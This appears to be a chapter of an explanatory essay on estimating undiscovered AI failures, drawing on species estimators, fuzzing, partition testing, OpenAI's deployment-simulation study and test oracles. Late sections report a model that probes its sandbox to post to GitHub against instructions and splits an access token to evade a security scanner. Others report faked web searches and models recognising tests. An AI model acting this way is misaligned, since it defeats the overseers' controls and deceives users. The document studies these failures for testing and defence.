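The estimate is even rougher when the sample is very small. Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, discuss a language model that answered the question "Which oil producer is a close ally of the United States?" fifteen times. The answers had six different meanings, three of which came up once, so the estimated chance of a new meaning is 3/15, or 20%. If one of those three had come up twice, the estimate would have been 13%. Their correction moves the estimate towards 50% when much of the evidence comes from items seen once. In this example it gives 20.4%, which is only slightly closer to the 21% they assumed to be the true value. They report larger gains for small samples with many rare items.

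An estimate of zero does not rule out unseen kinds of failure. If every kind in the sample has occurred at least twice, f₁ (the number of kinds seen exactly once) is zero, and so is the estimate. But a failure that affects 1 in 100,000 conversations still has a 90% chance of being absent from 10,000 transcripts. After a run with no failures, the 3/n upper bound on the failure rate is more informative than the estimate of zero.

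### How sorting changes the answer

Suppose the six failures that occurred once in the 10,000 transcripts were these:

- The assistant claimed to have checked live prices when it had not.
- It claimed to have checked a visa rule when it had not.
- It claimed to have checked a baggage policy when it had not.
- It claimed to have phoned a hotel when it had not.
- It changed currency halfway through a quotation.
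- It suggested a connection too short for the airport.

A second reviewer might reasonably merge the first four kinds into one, "claims a check it did not make". That kind would then have occurred four times, and only two kinds would have occurred once. With the same assistant and the same transcripts, the estimated chance of a new kind would drop from 0.06% to 0.02%, and the Chao1 estimate of unseen kinds would drop from six to less than one.

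The two reviewers' estimates answer different questions, so neither reviewer is mistaken. The first would count "claims to have checked the weather" as a new kind of failure, and the second would file it as another unmade check. An estimate of the chance of a new kind of failure is therefore meaningful only together with the rule for deciding when two failures are the same kind. A company could make its testing look more complete by using broader categories, while a reviewer who treated every failure as unique would keep finding new kinds for as long as failures occurred.

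Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, show the same effect in data from wearable sensors. They estimated what share of real use falls into situations with too few examples in the data. Sorting the recordings by activity alone gave 14 kinds of situation, adding the sensor's tilt gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. The poorly covered share rose at each step, although the recordings were the same.

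With still finer sorting, about 95% of use fell into situations with fewer than five examples. Pal and colleagues found about the same share among 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code, and take the agreement as evidence that the method works across fields. But 275 admissions spread over a long list of diagnoses will leave very few for most diagnoses, so the figure may mainly reflect how finely they sorted a small sample.

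Published lists of language-model errors raise a similar doubt. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) compares several, including one with 17 categories for at least 10,000 failures on mixed tasks and another with 15 to 20 for about 300,000 failures in mathematics. The second list covers up to about thirty times as many failures with about the same number of categories, perhaps because people find 15 to 20 headings convenient. The paper notes that such totals don't show how the number of categories grew as failures accumulated. It proposes repeatedly drawing smaller samples from the failures and plotting the number of kinds found against sample size. If the curve is still rising at the largest sample size, more kinds are likely to appear.

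### Software testing as species discovery

Software engineers use these methods with fuzzers, programs that feed other software huge numbers of randomly generated inputs to make it fail. If a fuzzer has run for a week without a crash, its user has to decide whether to run it for another week. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, short for "Software Testing and Analysis as Discovery of Species", treats this as an ecology problem. Each input is like a captured animal, and its species is what the program did with it.

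The user can define species in several ways, such as by the lines of code an input runs or the type of memory error it exposes. In Böhme's main example, a species is the path an input takes through the code, together with whether the program crashed. Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL on a widely used library for reading images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once. Dividing 447 by 63.6 million gives a chance of about 7 in a million that the next input takes a new path. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had occurred exactly once, and the chance had fallen to about 0.8 in a million.

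These figures also put an upper limit on the chance of a crash. If the program hasn't crashed yet, every input that would crash it belongs to a species that the fuzzer hasn't seen. The chance that the next input causes a crash therefore can't be greater than the chance that it belongs to a new species. Böhme uses the term "residual risk" for the chance that the next input triggers an error not yet found, and uses the Good–Turing estimate as an upper bound on it.

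The bound suggests a way to look for failures in AI systems without defining them first. The travel team could sort transcripts by the sequence of tools the assistant used. "Replied about fares without searching" would then be a species whether or not anyone thought it was wrong. If the team has found no failures, the chance of a new sequence is an upper limit on the chance of any failure that always comes with a new sequence. It doesn't limit the chance of failures that can occur in a familiar sequence, such as a search followed by a misreading of the result.

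John Rushby, a computer scientist, objected in 1992 to extrapolating from software tests. Engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points because its behaviour changes smoothly from one load to the next. Software can behave well on one input and fail on another that is almost identical, so Rushby saw little reason to expect untested cases to resemble tested ones. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, replies that the species estimators use only how often each species occurs in a random sample, so they don't assume that similar inputs behave alike.

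That answers Rushby's objection to estimating overall rates, but not the worry about a particular dangerous input. Böhme concedes that anyone can write a program with a branch that almost no input reaches, but replies that typical programs aren't like that. Even for such a program, the estimate can still be accurate, because a branch that almost never runs adds almost nothing to the chance that the next random input does something new. But the estimate shouldn't reassure someone whose attackers will search for that branch.

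The bound also depends on three conditions that Böhme states. It covers only inputs that the fuzzer can produce, and only errors that the checking software can recognise. The chance of sampling each species must also stay roughly the same throughout the test, which is hard to achieve with modern fuzzers.

### When the tests adapt to earlier results

When an input reaches new code, AFL keeps it and generates variations on it, so its inputs are not independent. The variations make neighbouring code easier to reach. This finds bugs efficiently, but it changes the probabilities that the estimate assumes are fixed.

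Böhme's own results show that these estimates can be inaccurate. Ten minutes into one run, the fuzzer had covered 70.5% of the program's statements, and the formula predicted 71.7% at fifteen minutes. Coverage instead reached 83.3%, a jump that Böhme attributes to AFL's adaptive sampling. The estimated number of paths was also unstable. Böhme reports that AFL had found 77.6% of all reachable paths after 12 hours and 97.9% after 24, which implies totals of about 6,400 and 5,200. By the end of the week, AFL had found 5,392. The first estimate was too high and the second too low, although both were close enough to help someone decide whether to keep fuzzing.

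In 2018 Böhme thought this bias would shrink as a run continued, because the fuzzer makes fewer and fewer discoveries to adapt to. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the ordinary estimators substantially understate the risk when a fuzzer adapts. An engineer who stops when the estimate reaches an acceptable level might need a run orders of magnitude longer for the actual risk to fall that low. They propose new estimators that allow for the adaptation.

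The estimate can also be too high, because one run of a program usually executes many code elements, some of which always occur together. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an invented example in which the hundredth run enters a large, rarely visited part of a program. The number of elements seen exactly once rises from 4 to 1,021, and dividing by the 100 runs gives an impossible probability of 10.21. The paper's correction instead counts the runs that contain at least one such element. Three runs do, so the corrected estimate is 3%. On eight real programs, the median error of the corrected estimate was a fifth of the original's.

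Both problems can arise in tests of AI systems. Many automated tools for finding AI failures keep the prompts that produced something interesting and write variations on them, much as AFL does. If such a tool has just learned to hold long conversations with the assistant, the number of failures that occurred only once in its earlier, shorter conversations poorly predicts what it will find next. One long agent run can also contain a dozen unfamiliar failures with a single cause, such as a database going offline. Counting transcripts with at least one new failure, as Lee and Böhme count runs, would keep that run from dominating the estimate. The simplest protection against adaptive bias is to set aside a random sample of ordinary conversations for the estimate and use the adaptive tool only to find failures.

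### Uses on AI systems

Most uses of these methods on language models in 2025 and 2026 have counted things other than kinds of failure. Vipulanandan and colleagues counted the different meanings of a model's answers. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) estimates how much a model knows but has not yet shown, such as theorems it would produce with further queries. Like the basic Good–Turing estimate, its method assumes each query is an independent draw from the same distribution.

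Capture–recapture, another method from ecology, fits the travel team's problem more closely. Ecologists mark the animals in one catch and count how many turn up in the next. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) describes earlier work that used this method to estimate how complete a language-model security audit was, treating each way of conducting the audit as a separate catch.

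Two reviewers of the same transcripts could use their lists to estimate how many kinds of failure they both missed. If one finds twelve kinds, the other finds ten, and eight are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10/8, or fifteen. Together they have found fourteen, so about one is missing. The calculation assumes that one reviewer's chance of finding a kind doesn't depend on whether the other found it. Reviewers with the same training tend to notice the same things, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. This problem would probably be particularly bad with two judge models from the same developer. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* points out that such dependence is a known weakness of the method, and that reviewers can't tell from the lists alone whether the assumption holds.

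### Severity, graders and changing use

The estimate of 0.06% would be the same whether the unseen failures were minor, such as odd date formats, or serious, such as booking flights nobody had asked for. Pal and colleagues suggest weighting each situation by how much harm a mistake there would cause. This works for a wearable sensor because engineers can list the possible positions and movements in advance, but nobody can weight a failure without some idea of what it is. A high estimate can justify reading more transcripts, but a low one is a poor reason to stop if a single failure could do serious harm.

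The estimate also depends on a grader who can tell an unfamiliar kind of failure from a familiar one, or from no failure at all. If the grader marks every pretended price check as a correct answer, those transcripts join the largest group in the sample and add nothing to f₁, however many there are. Böhme describes the same gap in security testing, where a fuzzer may trigger an attack that gives a user forbidden privileges without the checking software detecting it.

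A judge model that must choose from twelve labels can never report a thirteenth kind of failure. As the sample grows and each label comes up a second time, the estimated chance of seeing a new kind falls to zero, which an evaluator could mistake for a sign that testing is nearly complete. Adding the label "other" isn't enough, because once two unrelated failures share that label, neither counts as a kind seen once. Someone has to sort the failures labelled "other" by hand, or at least compare them with one another.

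The estimate also assumes, like the 3/n bound, that later use will resemble the sample. If all 10,000 transcripts come from a spring when the fare service was fast, the 0.06% figure doesn't apply to a summer when the service is slow and pretended checks are common.

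## How the choice of inputs decides which failures can appear

Even a perfect grader will miss a failure that no test triggers. Whether a test triggers it depends on the inputs and environment the evaluators choose.

Software engineers call it partition testing when evaluators choose cases to fill a list of categories, and random testing when they draw cases at random from real use. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, trace the disagreement between supporters of the two methods to two books from the late 1970s. One called random testing probably the poorest way to design tests, and the other recommended it for a program's final test.

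### The chance of reaching a failure

As in the earlier calculations, the chance that n random tests include a failure affecting a share θ of real use is

1 − (1 − θ)^n

For category tests, the evaluators run n_i tests in category i, where a share θ_i of cases fail. All the tests in that category pass with probability (1 − θ_i)^(n_i). Multiplying these probabilities over all the categories (written ∏) gives the chance of missing the failure altogether, so the chance of finding it is

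1 − ∏ (1 − θ_i)^(n_i)

The travel team has four categories: flights, hotels, baggage and visas. Some travellers also ask for help with a letter of complaint to an airline, and in 0.1% of all conversations the assistant invents a booking reference for the letter. None of the four categories includes complaint letters, so θ_i is zero in each of them and the team has no chance of finding the failure, however many tests it runs. A random sample of 1,000 conversations has a 63% chance of including at least one example of the failure.

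Suppose travellers with two passports account for 0.1% of conversations and get the wrong entry rules half the time. If the team has a category for them, ten tests in that category have a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.5^10) of finding the failure. But the failure occurs in only 0.05% of all conversations, so 100 random conversations have a 5% chance of including it, and 1,000 have a 39% chance.

Category tests did well in the second example because someone had thought of travellers with two passports. But nobody had to guess what the assistant would get wrong about them. Tests built from a list of situations can reveal kinds of failure that their designers didn't anticipate, as long as those failures happen in situations on the list.

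### The debate among software engineers

Duran and Ntafos (1984) simulated random tests and category tests, and found that category tests were only slightly better at finding failures. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, thought this result so counterintuitive that they repeated the simulations with many variations, changing how many categories contained failures, how often tests in those categories failed and how many tests each category received. Random tests were at least 80% as effective as category tests in every variation of the original model.

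Category tests did clearly better only in new models where the extra tests went to regions with high failure rates. Hamlet and Taylor concluded that dividing up the inputs helps when testers already suspect where the failures are. They accepted that some division of the inputs would expose every fault in a program, but testers would need to know the faults to identify it.

Their practical advice was "suspicion testing", which means running extra tests on the parts of a program most likely to cause trouble. Their examples include code by the least experienced programmer, code changed late in the project, and code that makes a designer uneasy. A tester can act on that unease without being able to say what might go wrong. The travel team could likewise run extra tests on a tool it connected the week before release.

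Hamlet and Taylor also warned against treating a set of category tests with no failures as evidence of reliability. If a program passes one test in each of 100 categories, testers can be confident only that it fails less than about once in 25 uses. To be 99% confident that it fails less than once in a million uses, they would need about 4.6 million random tests without a failure.

How testers divide their tests among categories also affects their chance of finding a failure. If flights make up 90% of travel conversations and a failure occurs only in 0.1% of flight conversations, 1,000 tests drawn at random from travel conversations have a 59% chance of finding it. If the team instead runs 250 tests in each of its four categories, the chance falls to 22%, because only 250 of the tests involve flights.

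Chen and colleagues describe a way to avoid this loss called proportional sampling, which gives each category a number of tests proportional to its size. They report a proof that, for a fixed total number of tests, this is the only allocation guaranteed to do at least as well as random testing wherever the failures lie.

The guarantee holds because the geometric average of a set of numbers is never higher than their ordinary average. Under random testing, the chance that one test passes is the ordinary average of the categories' pass rates, weighted by size. Proportional sampling replaces this with the geometric average, so its tests are never more likely to miss the failure than random tests are.

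Proportional sampling usually improves only modestly on random testing. In an experiment on published programs with deliberately inserted errors, one version of it did better by 7.5% on average and by 27% at most. Ntafos objected in 1998 that the method makes a stronger strategy work like a weaker one. Chen and colleagues replied that random tests can miss a small category, whereas proportional sampling gives it at least one test. They recommend the method as a cautious choice for testers who know nothing about where the failures are, not as the best choice in every case.

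The guarantee requires the categories to cover every possible input, which the travel team's four categories don't. The team could add a fifth category, "everything else", and fill it with real conversations that don't fit the other four. If these make up 5% of traffic, the invented booking references occur in 2% of them. Fifty tests from this category have a 64% chance of finding the failure, about the same as 1,000 random conversations, and 200 tests have a 98% chance. The team only needs to recognise the topics already on its list, so it can oversample situations that nobody has described.

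These comparisons treat failure rates as fixed numbers. Gutjahr (1999), in *Partition testing vs. random testing*, treated them as uncertain, which is closer to a tester's real position, and found that this favours category tests. With k categories, category tests can be up to k times as likely as random tests to find a failure.

A simple example shows how the advantage can become so large. A program has 20 features, each with an independent 1% chance of being completely broken, and nearly everyone uses the same one. Twenty tests drawn at random from actual use will almost all land on that feature, so they have little more than a 1% chance of finding a broken feature. Testing each feature once raises that chance to 18%.

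The better method also depends on what testers want to achieve. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) compared testing methods by how reliable a program was after engineers had fixed everything the tests found. A method that finds many failures can do badly by this measure if those failures hardly ever occur in real use. Random tests tend to find the most common failures first. But the measure ignores how serious failures are. Hamlet and Taylor thought that category tests were the only way to look for rare catastrophes.

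The choice between random and category testing also depends on how much effort each takes. Duran and Ntafos's results implied that 32 random tests would find as many failures as 25 category tests, so random testing is more efficient if designing the categories takes more effort than running seven extra tests. *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* examines how much effort the analysis behind each systematic test can take before random testing becomes more efficient. Running an extra prompt through a language model usually takes little effort, which favours random tests, but someone still has to judge the reply.

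### Replaying real conversations with an unreleased model

Random testing needs data on real use, which Chen and colleagues note is often hard to find. A new product has no users yet, different customers use it differently, and their habits change. AI companies can partly solve the first problem, because a new model often replaces an older one that people already use.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published a large study of this approach in June 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method with five steps:

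1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit that searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on the team's list.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, write fixed grading instructions for every kind, and measure how often each one occurs.
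5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations and compare the results with the forecasts.

Nobody writes test prompts, so nobody has to guess where the new model will fail. Evaluators can get wider coverage by replaying more conversations.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with names and other identifying details removed. The replies came from four successive models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, in the versions that reason before answering. The team tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the others concerned dishonesty, such as inventing tool results. A GPT-5 model graded the replies.

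For GPT-5.4, the team preregistered three hypotheses, meaning that it recorded them before looking at the real outcomes.

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| The forecasts are more accurate than assuming that the previous model's rates will continue | Not supported: better in 11 of 20 categories, but not on average |
| The forecasts are more accurate than estimates from prompts that made earlier models misbehave | Better in 6 of 9 categories and on average (p = 0.047), but only suggestive |
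| No new kind of misaligned behaviour occurs in about 0.003% of replies or more | The audit found none |

The second result is only suggestive because, after seeing the outcomes, the team found an error in its estimates from the earlier prompts, and correcting it made the comparison closer. The forecasts were also not made entirely in advance. The team filed the first set in March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, then improved the simulation and replaced them on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

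The simulation was most useful when a rate changed considerably. Across the three model changes, 13 comparable rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of them, against 7 for the difficult prompts. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. These results concern known kinds of failure, but they show that replayed conversations can bring out much of the behaviour that later appears in real use.

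The sample excludes business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and traffic from outside developers who build products on the models. Replaying more conversations from this sample can't reveal a failure that occurs only when a user attaches a file, just as it can't reveal the invented booking references.

The dates of the sample also matter. Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between models, although OpenAI was also changing the models' instructions during those weeks. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period, and later thought the most recent ones would probably have been better.

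Evaluators outside OpenAI don't have these conversations, so the team also tried 100,000 from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent data. Outside evaluators could therefore use old public conversations for a rough check, at least for models that people use in a similar way.

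### Calculator hacking

Williams and colleagues know of only one significant new kind of misaligned behaviour that appeared in ChatGPT during the period they studied. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. They call this calculator hacking, and it closely resembles the travel assistant's pretended price check.

When OpenAI replayed older conversations using GPT-5.1, the automated audit picked out calculator hacking, although nobody had chosen the conversations to provoke it. The audit would have found this behaviour before release if OpenAI had run it then. OpenAI points out that realistic conversations can bring out behaviour that was absent from the original traffic. Old conversations can therefore reveal new failures, because a new model may respond to them differently.

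This is good evidence that broad samples can contain failures that nobody designed a test for. It is weaker evidence about the whole process of discovering failures, because the researchers already knew about calculator hacking when they ran the audit. Williams and colleagues call the result limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity, since it rests on one relatively common behaviour.

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was also for calculator hacking. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The team would have come closer by assuming that GPT-5.2's rate of 11 per 100,000 would continue.

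To separate errors caused by the simulated environment from those caused by different conversations, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer both its own real conversations and GPT-5.2's in that environment. Most of the largest errors came from the environment, and without them no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference in how the simulation and the live product ran the model, which they have since corrected.

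An error like this could also hide a new kind of failure. A failure with a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 would occur about three times in 200,000 simulated replies, and one with a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 would occur about 70 times. An audit that needs ten examples to notice a pattern would probably miss the failure in the simulation, even though it was much more common in real use. Calculator hacking was already on the list by then, so nobody was relying on the audit to discover it in GPT-5.4.

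### Where the 0.003% threshold comes from

The third hypothesis concerned real conversations after release, not simulated ones. The team searched about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, from two weeks in March 2026, for new kinds of misaligned behaviour. In an appendix to the study, the team explains how rare a new kind would have to be for the search to be likely to miss it.

The calculation assumes that the search will find any new kind that occurs at least ten times in the sample. It also assumes that there are at most ten new kinds. The researchers accepted a 5% chance that at least one sufficiently common kind would occur fewer than ten times, which allows 0.5% for each of the ten. They then looked for the smallest rate θ that satisfies

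Pr[Binomial(700,000, θ) < 10] ≤ 0.05/10

The left side is the chance that a failure with rate θ occurs fewer than ten times in 700,000 independent cases. Solving for θ gives 0.00286%, or about 1 in 35,000. A failure with this rate would occur 20 times in the sample on average.

The 3/n rule would give a limit of about 0.0004% for a sample of this size, almost seven times lower, but it applies only if the grader would recognise a failure from a single case. Requiring ten cases and allowing for ten different kinds of failure raises the limit.

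The search found no new kind of failure. If its assumptions hold, this is a fairly strong result for the conversations in the sample, but rare failures are still possible. In a service with a million conversations a day, a failure just below the threshold would occur nearly 30 times a day. The assumption that the search finds every kind of failure with ten cases is also very demanding, and the main evidence for it is calculator hacking.

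Replaying conversations before release has a similar limit. OpenAI says that in its experiments the method could not be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations where misbehaviour is likely, then correcting the estimates for this. They add that this won't work if a new model's abilities create risks that old conversations don't bring out.

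### Tests that models can recognise

Random draws from real use also avoid many of the signs that can let a model recognise a test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

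The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file named "solution.py". In many of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests, users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, only the cases it doesn't recognise can reveal a failure. Suppose such a model misbehaves in 1% of the cases it takes for real use. If it recognises 99% of 1,000 test cases, only ten can show the failure, and the chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%. If it recognises only 5% of them, 950 can show the failure, and the chance is over 99.9%. If it recognises every case, the chance is zero, however many cases the evaluators add.

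The figures don't show that models behave this way. GPT-5.2 was asked directly and could study the whole transcript, whereas a model in the middle of a task may never consider whether it is in a test. The researchers therefore also searched the model's written reasoning for signs that it was thinking about oversight, which they call metagaming. They found such signs in 62% of transcripts from tests for scheming, compared with 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of simulated ones.

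*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of behavioural tests of alignment. If tests are easy to recognise, evaluators therefore can't assume that running more of them will eventually reveal everything a model does in real use.

Using real conversations as inputs doesn't remove every clue that the model is being tested. In the online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one participant said that tool errors and other surprises can prompt a model to mention that it may be in a test, in both real and simulated conversations. If so, a slow fare service might make the travel assistant suspect a test just when it would otherwise pretend to search.

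### What simulated tools leave out

A replayed conversation supplies the user's messages, but an agent also responds to what its tools return. Evaluators can't safely let an unreleased model send real emails or change real files, so they often simulate the tools.

*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank does this for customer-service agents. Its engineers can simulate 100 conversations in under ten minutes, and the method has caught faulty tool calls and a badly configured system before release. But the simulated tools return invented responses in the right format, so the tests don't cover delays, lasting changes to data or the behaviour of the real systems behind the tools. A similar test of the travel assistant would include a slow fare service only if someone thought to add the delay.

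Williams and colleagues tried to make simulated tools more realistic using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with coding agents. A second model simulated the tools. It could consult the original record, the project's code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only versions of online services. To measure realism, the researchers showed another model one real and one simulated continuation and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time when the simulator had these sources, close to the 50% expected for a perfect imitation, and 11.6% of the time when the simulator did not.

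The original record can also reproduce temporary breakdowns, such as a lost connection. Williams and colleagues say that unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour, so a simulation in which every tool works will miss some of the most useful cases. From such a record, the travel team could recreate a slow afternoon without knowing that slowness mattered. But the record is less helpful when the new model acts very differently from the old one, because it doesn't show what would have happened next.

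### A model that worked for longer than its tests

A month after the simulation study, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) described failures that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured. The failures came from an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods, and OpenAI found them during limited, monitored use by its staff.

In one case, the model was working on a public competition to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but the competition's instructions asked for a submission on the public website GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, the restricted environment meant to keep it off outside sites, and then made the public submission. Earlier models had given up at the same barrier.

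In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A security scanner blocked it after detecting an access token, a kind of password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner never detected the whole token. The model wrote in its reasoning that it did this to get past the scanner.

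Recordings of past use would not normally contain these situations. Earlier models stopped at the barrier, so their records end where the new model began to misbehave. Even if evaluators gave such a record to the new model, a method that generates only the next reply would probably show one more attempt to solve the problem, not an hour of searching for a way out. Williams and colleagues had warned in June that their results did not show the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do. OpenAI does not say whether deployment simulation was among the tests that missed these failures.

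Short tests can also miss failures, and running more of them may not help. If a model tries to get past a barrier once a minute, and each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, it will succeed in about 10% of ten-minute tests and 45% of one-hour tests. Six ten-minute tests would then be as informative as a single one-hour test. But if each attempt builds on what the model learned from earlier ones, and success takes at least 40 minutes, no number of ten-minute tests will show the model succeeding. Leaving out long tasks then has the same effect as leaving a category off the list.

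A failure can also consist of a sequence of actions that each look acceptable alone. For example, splitting a piece of text, storing the parts and joining them again are ordinary steps in programming. OpenAI concluded that checking each action separately was no longer enough, and that its monitoring had to consider where a whole series of actions was leading.

OpenAI's tests had not found these failures before, but people in the field already knew that a model might break out of a sandbox. The case is therefore stronger evidence that testing can find failures earlier tests missed than that it can find failures nobody had thought of.

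OpenAI concludes that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior" and that companies should combine testing with limited, monitored use. Monitored use is also a kind of sampling, and it revealed these failures because the tasks were real and lasted long enough. But failures found this way have real consequences. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other competitors had already seen it and used its method in their own entries.

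After pausing access to the model, OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can stop it. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The incidents gave OpenAI new categories to test, much as Hamlet and Taylor's suspicion testing concentrates on code that has failed before. Hamlet and Taylor also warned that once engineers have fixed the faults such tests look for, passing the tests again provides little evidence about other failures.

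## Whether a grader recognises a failure it was not told to look for

An input can trigger a failure without anyone learning of it. Testing reveals the failure only if the transcript contains evidence of it and a grader notices that something is wrong.

### What the transcript has to contain

In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues suggest that testers might need to record more than a system's input and output. Its behaviour may also depend on its settings, the contents of a database or a shortage of memory. Testers can also observe how long the program ran, how much power it used and what it changed.

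In the travel test, the speed of the fare service affects the assistant even though it isn't in any prompt. A team that doesn't know what it is looking for can't know which records it will need, so it has a reason to keep more records than its scoring rules require.

A grader can also miss evidence because it sees only part of the output. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, had people and a judge model grade the same answers to maths problems. They disagreed on only four cases about whether the answer was correct. In two of these, the people reported no final answer, while the judge found a correct one. Beesetty had cut the people's copies to about 4,000 characters, so they never saw the end.

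### The oracle problem

Barr and colleagues define the oracle problem as the difficulty of telling correct behaviour from possibly incorrect behaviour for a given input. They describe an oracle as a function that takes a record of a system's inputs and outputs, and returns true if the behaviour is acceptable and false if it isn't. For some records, it may return no verdict.

They compare the oracle D with an imaginary oracle G that is always right. D is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a), meaning everything it accepts is correct. It is complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a), meaning it accepts everything that is correct. An unsound oracle lets failures through, and an incomplete one raises false alarms.

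The travel team's accuracy rule is unsound because it accepts a reply with the right fare even when the search was faked. The team could make the rule sound by rejecting every reply, but then someone would have to sort through 1,000 rejections. Barr and colleagues say that oracles can't in general be both sound and complete. Until someone decides how old a "live" fare can be, even G is undefined for the nine-minute-old fares.

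Most research on oracles assumes that a description of correct behaviour exists. Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications from 1978 to 2012. Of these, 317 concern oracles based on a formal specification, and 245 concern oracles derived from other material, such as documentation or an earlier version of the program. Another 76 concern implicit oracles, which need no description of the particular program. The other 56 are about what to do when no automatic oracle exists and a person has to judge.

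### Graders that start from a specification

A specified oracle compares behaviour with a written standard. The accuracy rule is an informal example, with the reference fares as its standard. Such an oracle catches new instances of the kind of failure its standard covers, such as a wrong baggage limit that nobody predicted, but it usually misses other kinds of failure.

A specification covers more failures when it states something that must hold in every run. *Oracles for Random Testing*, a post on computer scientist John Regehr's blog, recommends having a program check its own internal consistency. One reader describes writing such checks for a garbage collector, the part of a program that frees unused memory, before writing the collector. The checks ran before and after every collection, so they could expose damaged memory whatever mistake had caused it.

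A comparable rule for the travel assistant would be that every action it claims must appear in the tool log. A team worried about invented bookings might write this rule and then also catch made-up price checks and phone calls to hotels. But a rule this broad already forbids those failures, so catching them depends mostly on someone having thought of the rule.

### Graders that compare one run with another

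A derived oracle often works by comparison. Suppose the old version of the travel assistant searched in all 1,000 runs and the new version searched in 970. Comparing the two picks out the 30 runs without a search, although nobody wrote a rule about searching. This kind of oracle can therefore catch new kinds of failure, but not a failure that both versions share. Someone still has to decide whether a difference is a fault or an improvement. Language models word their replies differently each time, so the team would need to compare something that varies less than the text, such as the sequence of tool calls.

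Some tools infer a program's rules from records of its runs. From 970 normal transcripts, such a tool might infer that a search comes before every price claim, and then flag the 30 exceptions. But if the assistant had only pretended to search in most runs, the tool would have treated that as normal. People don't reliably correct such mistakes either. Barr and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who checked rules inferred from Java programs by a tool misclassified half of the incorrect ones.

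Metamorphic testing runs a system on related inputs and checks whether the outputs agree as they should. Testers may not know which words a spellchecker should flag in a long document, but they know that extra spaces shouldn't change which words it flags, so they can add spaces, run it again and compare the results. The travel team could ask for the same fare twice, once with a spelling mistake. If the assistant searches the first time and guesses the second, the two fares may differ, and the team learns that something is wrong without knowing the correct fare. The test misses the problem if the assistant makes the same guess both times.

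The choice of relation strongly affects whether a test finds bugs. A reader of *Oracles for Random Testing* tested mathematical software with the identity sin²x + cos²x = 1 and found little, but a slightly more complicated identity exposed a bug.

Another relation in the post fits the travel assistant particularly well. If a system is supposed to cope with temporary faults, deliberately causing one shouldn't change what it does. The team could run each prompt once with a normal fare service and once with a slow one, then compare the tool calls. The search would be missing from some of the slow runs. The team could find this by applying a general recipe that software engineers already use, without suspecting the assistant of pretending. Metamorphic tests can catch new kinds of failure, as long as the failure breaks a relation that somebody chose to check.

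### Why a crash reveals bugs that nobody foresaw

An implicit oracle relies on knowledge that applies to nearly every program. A crash, for example, almost certainly means that something has gone wrong, and a tester can tell this without knowing what the program is for. Barr and colleagues explain that fuzzing works because this rule holds for all inputs, whereas a written specification usually relates particular inputs to particular outputs. A fuzzer can therefore feed a program random input and still detect a failure. It also saves the input that caused the crash, which gives an engineer a starting point for debugging.

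A familiar symptom may have a cause that nobody has imagined. Engineers can find many unforeseen bugs by checking a single rule, "the program must not crash". Even this rule has exceptions, since a crash is a good result for a program built to find crashes.

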